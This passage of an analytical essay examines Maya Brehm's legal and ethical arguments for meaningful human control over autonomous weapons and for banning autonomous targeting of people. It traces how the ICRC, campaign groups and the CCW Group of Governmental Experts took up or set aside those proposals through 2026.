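If the sentry kills the man, the right to life requires the state to hold an effective, independent inquiry that can establish whether the force was justified. The European Court has also applied this duty in armed conflict. Brehm concludes that people must be able to give a concise, intelligible account of how the sentry's data led it to classify him as a target. She thinks that using a technology that makes such an inquiry impossible from the outset would seem to violate the right to life. The need for such an account was a serious obstacle in 2017 because common machine-learning methods did not produce one.

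Even without an account of the software, a video of the shooting could show whether the man was armed. But the lawfulness of lethal force also depends on whether the official who used it could reasonably believe that he was an imminent threat. If no official formed any belief about him, investigators have no belief to assess. A video is also of little use if the state keeps it secret. Israel's Sentry Tech guns on the Gaza border, which had human operators, reportedly recorded constantly, but the army refused to say how many Palestinians the system had killed.

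Brehm also wants a human involved before a weapon fires, to protect people's dignity. An algorithm that treats a man as dangerous because he resembles other people predicts his behaviour from theirs. She compares this to mandatory death sentences, which the US Supreme Court rejected in 1976 because they treated people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". The comparison works well for policing, where the law already requires attention to the individual. It is less persuasive for hostilities, because soldiers who lawfully fire on an enemy unit do not consider its members one by one either.

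### Is the CCW the place for human rights law?

In Brehm's view, existing law already sets all these limits, but governments disagree about what it means and when it applies. They might keep the old rules but reinterpret them to suit the technology. She therefore wanted an explicit legal duty to exercise meaningful human control. Speaking to the Geneva Academy, she said that action was urgent and that the GGE was "well placed to formulate such a requirement".

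The United States had already accepted part of her starting point. On 16 April 2015, the U.S. Delegation (2015) told the CCW meeting that human rights and national law would play "a vital role" in discussions of autonomous weapons for law enforcement and for border or crowd control, and that IHL "primarily" governs armed conflict. The U.S. position assigns each setting its own main body of law, whereas Brehm thinks that human rights law and IHL both apply in war and that the balance between them can shift during a single operation.

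The U.S. Delegation also described Pentagon policy at the time. Human-supervised autonomous weapons could defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks without higher-level approval, but they needed that approval to select people as targets. The sentry in Brehm's example would have needed it.

States disagreed about the law when the GGE discussed it in November 2017. Acheson (2017), in *Losing control*, a Reaching Critical Will report from the meeting, recorded that Brazil was interested in an international standard based on both IHL and human rights law, while France thought IHL was sufficient. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC said that complying with IHL might require constant supervision and a communication link that would let an operator adjust or cancel a mission. She also warned that states reviewing new weapons separately could reach inconsistent results.

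Lawand's remarks are close to Brehm's position on hostilities. Lawand's ICRC colleague Neil Davison had commented on a draft of Brehm's study, so the ICRC probably knew of it, but the resemblance does not prove that Brehm influenced the organisation. Acheson's summary does not mention Brehm.

The scope of the CCW is the obstacle to Brehm's proposal. She points out that the convention covers international and civil wars, but not riots or the use of weapons for law enforcement, even during a war. A new protocol with the same scope could require human control over the sentry at the military base, but not over the same model at a palace or on a peaceful border, where her legal case against autonomous fire is strongest.

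This is a good reason not to rely on the CCW alone, but human rights law is still relevant there. Delegates who write rules for hostilities need to know when those rules stop applying, and in the lull Brehm describes, this can happen while the weapon is still switched on. Manufacturers also sell the same guns to armies and civilian security services, so a design requirement for one market could affect the other.

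Human rights bodies can address policing directly, and some had done so before her study. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights said in 2015 that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. In 2016 two UN special rapporteurs, including Heyns, recommended to the Human Rights Council that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control.

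The mismatch remains in the GGE's recent work. The characterisation in its December 2025 rolling text depends on what a weapon can do, not where it is used, so it would cover a sentry weapon at a palace as well as one at the front. But an instrument with the convention's usual scope would bind the weapon's owner only in armed conflict. In March 2026, the campaign group Privacy International (2026) was still urging negotiators to treat privacy and data protection as "core human rights obligations" instead of side issues. Brehm had raised the same concern in 2017, because a weapon that looks for particular people or patterns of behaviour must first watch everyone within its range.

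## Why did she argue in 2019 that autonomous weapons should not target people?

In *Targeting people*, Brehm argued that autonomous weapons would sometimes kill people whom the law protects and would wrong even those whom soldiers may lawfully kill. Article 36 published this short policy note for the CCW meeting of November 2019. The word "lethal" in the official name of the talks had raised the question of whether the talks were mainly about weapons aimed at people. Brehm wanted states to ban autonomous attacks on people and regulate other uses of autonomous weapons.

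The note is about armed conflict, whereas much of her 2017 study was about policing and border guarding. The weapons she discusses rely on a target profile, a stored description of what to attack. A sensor collects data, software compares the data with the profile, and the weapon fires at a match without anyone checking first. A profile of a person can contain only features a sensor can register, such as an outline or a gesture.

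### Who would the weapon hit?

In an invented example, a commander sends a small armed drone along a line of trees to attack anyone carrying a rifle. Four people match the profile. The first is an enemy soldier on patrol, and the second is a farmer with a hunting gun. The third is an army medic, who may carry a light weapon without losing legal protection. The fourth, an unconscious soldier with his rifle strapped to him, is hors de combat, or out of the fight. Under IHL, the commander may attack only the soldier on patrol.

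As another example, Brehm argued that detecting a firearm does not show that someone is a lawful target, even if the machine also considers the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, or a soldier is trying to surrender, depends on the circumstances, and lawyers still dispute the tests. She doubted that anyone could encode such categories adequately.

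She also thought a machine's evidence about a person's status would be too weak. IHL requires an attacker to presume that a person is protected if their status is in doubt. A machine would have to overcome that presumption despite the confusion of battle, faulty equipment and an enemy trying to deceive it.

Brehm compared autonomous targeting of people with "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who fit a pattern associated with terrorism but whose identities the attackers do not know. Some people cite these strikes as proof that sensor data can identify lawful targets. Brehm replied that the patterns match the legal categories poorly and put civilian men of "military age" at particular risk. People intervened before and during each use of force, so the strikes were not autonomous and are better evidence of bad categories than of machine error. However, an autonomous weapon could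 use the same categories with nobody there to notice a mistake.

The argument about evidence will probably weaken as technology improves. Brehm wrote in 2019 that machines had difficulty detecting and tracking people in real conditions, and computer vision has advanced considerably since. A better camera might distinguish a hunting gun from an assault rifle, but it would not settle whether a farmer who keeps watch for a militia is taking a direct part in hostilities.

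### Clearing the area or waiting for better software

An army could try to avoid these mistakes by removing everyone from the area and controlling access to it, much as armies fence and mark minefields. Brehm feared that this would reverse the burden of proof. The law requires the attacker to show that a person is a lawful target, but once an army has declared a zone closed, people may expect a farmer who stayed behind to show that he is not one.

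She saw the same danger in making medics "machine-readable". If an army gave its medics transponders that the drone recognises, a medic whose transponder broke should still be protected, just as a medic without a red cross emblem is, because the emblem only makes the protection visible. But soldiers might start to treat anyone without a signal as a target.

This is a prediction about how attitudes would change, and Brehm gives no example of it happening. The Turkish minefield case from her 2017 study is mildly reassuring, because the European Court blamed the state for taking inadequate precautions. But the court was applying human rights law, and few people hurt in a war zone can expect a similar hearing.

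The other remedy is better software. Brehm's main example is the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which would keep a weapon from using lethal force unlawfully. She called such ideas "imaginary techno-fixes" because they treat legal and moral judgement as computation and would mean that states make policy around technology that does not yet exist.

Her warning about policy is sensible, but her claim about judgement does not fully answer Arkin's supporters. They could reply that the software doesn't need to understand the law as a lawyer does, as long as it attacks fewer protected people than frightened soldiers do.

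### What is wrong with killing a lawful target this way?

Even if the drone finds only the enemy soldier on patrol and kills him, Brehm still objects to how the decision came about. She calls the process unreasoned, unaccountable, unjust and inhumane.

By "unreasoned", she means that nobody decided to kill this man for reasons that applied to him at that moment. A commander can choose not to attack someone who fits the description of a lawful target. Brehm cites the legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti, who argue that commanders have a duty to keep exercising this discretion. The commander who released the drone made the choice before knowing that this soldier would be there.

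The idea goes back to her 2015 presentation in Geneva, which she quotes in a note. She told delegates that "meaningful" human control was partly about how people make sense of what they do, including whether it is right or wrong. Her case for human control therefore always involved more than limits on time and area.

Brehm repeated her 2017 point that the process is "unaccountable" if nobody can explain why the software classified the soldier as a target. She added that it is morally unfair to hold someone responsible for a system they could not properly understand or control.

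Her third charge, that the process is "unjust", concerns algorithmic bias. IHL prohibits adverse distinction on grounds such as race, sex or religion. A profile that treats young men as likely fighters gives civilian men less protection than civilian women. Someone may have designed the profile that way, or the software may have picked up the pattern from its data. Brehm thinks it is especially hard to justify distinctions based on characteristics that, unlike the insignia on a uniform, people cannot easily change.

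She also suggests, more tentatively, that bias could be unjust to combatants. For example, a system might recognise surrender reliably in some soldiers but not in others, who would then have less chance of being spared.

She uses "inhumane" to mean that the weapon treats a person as an object. She quotes Christof Heyns, who said that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

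Better engineering could answer some of these objections. A simple, well-tested profile might be explainable and free of bias, but it would not give anyone a reason for killing a particular soldier or make the weapon see him as a person. Brehm quotes a similar distinction from the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which held that the enduring ethical arguments apply to simple and sophisticated technology alike, in war and in peacetime.

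### Why she wanted a ban but thought it insufficient

Brehm concluded that at least some of these concerns were serious enough to justify a ban. She pointed out that states had often restricted weapons according to whether they were used against people or objects, as with exploding bullets, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and incendiary weapons.

Some earlier weapons restrictions are closer precedents than others. States restricted exploding bullets, blinding lasers and incendiary weapons largely because of the injuries they cause, whereas a drone that fires ordinary bullets causes ordinary wounds. Anti-personnel mines are a closer match, because the victim sets off the mine and nobody makes a decision about that person. But the treaty that banned them in 1997 was negotiated outside the CCW, where a few military powers could have blocked it.

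Another difference is military usefulness. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, pointed out that blinding lasers were a niche weapon that armies could easily give up, whereas autonomy could be useful in almost any weapon. A ban limited to attacks on people would require armies to give up less than a general ban, because they could still use autonomous weapons against missiles and tanks.

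Brehm did not want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to become an excuse for leaving other autonomous weapons unregulated. Many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, although she accepted that those might be justifiable in limited circumstances, which states had yet to define.

Brehm welcomed the particular concerns that a German army position paper of October 2019 raised about autonomous weapons intended mainly for use against people, but she saw a problem in its very narrow definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The weapon had to be primarily intended to use lethal force against people alone, and it had to perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control. A sentry gun built to fire at both people and trucks would fall outside this definition, as would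 one that fired rubber bullets or never learned from experience.

Brehm also rejected "lethal" as a basis for regulation. She quoted the ICRC's point that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside or nearby. Switzerland had said in 2016 that the talks should cover weapons that injure people, destroy objects or work through cyber operations.

The GGE on LAWS kept the word "lethal" but largely removed its effect. Under the group's December 2025 rolling text, a weapon can still count as a LAWS if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on 4 September 2026 that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, so the GGE's definition would not have the loophole in the German one. Switzerland and the ICRC had criticised the focus on lethality before Brehm did,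 and nothing links the change to her note.

### If a soldier may kill him, why not a machine?

Brehm accepted in her 2017 study that IHL lets soldiers kill enemy combatants because of their status, so it is reasonable to ask why a machine should have to meet a higher standard.

She had also accepted that this rule left some room for autonomous weapons. Her two positions are compatible, because the study mainly described existing law, whereas the note recommends a new rule. The ban on blinding lasers shows how such a rule can work, since it forbids a soldier to use a laser designed to blind an enemy permanently, even when the soldier may lawfully shoot that enemy dead.

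The note does not always distinguish existing law from proposed law. Brehm says it is "unacceptable" for commanders to bind their discretion in advance through algorithms, and she cites Lieblich and Benvenisti, who think autonomous weapons are already unlawful for this reason. If they are right, existing law would allow few of the uses she found it permitted in 2017, even against tanks. Her argument works better as a reason to change the law than as a description of it.

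### What about the people inside a tank?

If the drone attacked tanks instead, each with a crew of four, the crew members would die as the soldier on patrol did, without anyone considering them individually. If killing him by algorithm violates his dignity, it is hard to see why killing them does not violate theirs. Brehm's argument about the word "lethal" strengthens this objection, because it relies on the fact that attacks on objects kill people.

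The best reason for distinguishing between people and objects as targets is the risk of hitting someone protected. A tank is a military object wherever it is, and it usually remains one. A person can become protected within seconds by surrendering or losing consciousness, and a sensor may not detect the change. Tank crews can surrender too, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to support a rule. This defence relies on Brehm's argument about hitting the wrong people and abandons part of her argument about dignity.

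### Would machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Arkin and other supporters of autonomous weapons argue that, unlike soldiers, machines don't panic, take revenge or fire at imagined threats. A machine can also wait before returning fire, because it has no life of its own to protect. If such weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

Sauer accepts that the technology may eventually improve compliance with IHL, but thinks machines are more prone to mass error. A soldier who misreads a gesture makes one mistake, whereas the same fault in a thousand drones could produce a thousand mistakes before anyone notices. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that more people would die overall.

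Sauer's main objection is about dignity, and he thinks it holds even if no civilian is harmed. Critics reply that dignity has several meanings and no agreed definition. He answers that proportionality is also hard to define, yet IHL depends on it. He also cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because the law treated the passengers as mere instruments. The judgment gives his argument limited support, since the judges were protecting innocent passengers and did not extend that reasoning to the hijackers.

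He allows an exception for a warship that fires autonomously in desperate self-defence against a mass of missiles and perhaps crewed aircraft. This seems right, but it means that even a committed supporter of the dignity argument will sometimes put survival above dignity. Dignity alone will not persuade people who care most about the number of deaths to support Brehm's ban. The case for the ban is stronger while nobody can show that a machine reliably recognises who is surrendering, injured or a civilian.

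### Who took up the idea?

Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and a member of ICRAC, cites both of Brehm's papers in his article. He quotes the 2017 study to show that the parts of an autonomous weapon system can be intangible and spread over a wide area, which makes it unclear where the system begins and ends. This supports his view that states cannot regulate such systems by counting them the way they once counted missiles. He cites *Targeting people*, along with several other works, for the idea that states should regulate how people and machines share the targeting process. He does not cite it for the ban, and his discussion of dignity relies on other writers.

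Brehm's note quoted an April 2018 statement in which the ICRC told the GGE that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons designed for use against people. The ICRC (2021) later went further and recommended that states prohibit the use of autonomous weapons to target human beings.

The ICRC repeated the demand in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August. It found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. Its proposed ban would cover any LAWS triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel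 mine in the 1997 treaty.

The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying troops can be a lawful target, but it may no longer be one by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC described such prohibitions and restrictions as additions to existing IHL, so it too was asking for new law.

Article 36 (2024) called for a ban in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024. It compared the issue to anti-personnel mines and warned about bias and the treatment of soldiers who are hors de combat, as Brehm had done, but it did not cite her. The organisation had kept to a similar policy, but the overlap does not establish that her note shaped it. The submission also reassured governments that missile defences such as Iron Dome would remain legal, because they target weapons and because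 people can control where and for how long they operate.

Stop Killer Robots (formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots) also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and complained that the chair's rolling text did not contain one. Some participants again asked for an explicit ban at an online consultation for observers in January 2026, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026).

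### Did the GGE adopt a ban?

The GGE's draft report of July 2026 contained no ban on targeting people. The December 2025 rolling text had come close, with a provision that states should restrict LAWS to "military objects", which would seem to exclude people. But this was only one of several recommended measures, and the ICRC reported that the July draft no longer included the restriction.

Negotiators weakened the text in the final week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory committee, Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone. The chair's summary of the adopted elements did not mention a ban on targeting people.

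Under the December 2025 version of the text, states should prevent and mitigate "unintended bias" as far as possible. This would cover software that learned from its data to treat young men as fighters, but not clearly an army that deliberately designed a profile that way, although Brehm had objected to both.

In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, 70 of them members of the CCW. They backed talks on a text without a ban on targeting people, so the figure does not show how many want such a ban. Article 36 wrote in 2024 that "some states" did, but did not name them.

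Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and that lethal autonomous weapons systems could reduce the harm done in war. Türkiye said on 4 September that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

The forum may also have put the ban at a disadvantage. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) observe in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that working through the GGE focuses the discussion on a subset of IHL rules. Much of Brehm's case for the ban depends on moral and social considerations, which she complained in 2019 had "a difficult standing" in the CCW. Supporters can propose the ban again in the talks that the November 2026 Review Conference extended to 2028, but any one member can still block it.
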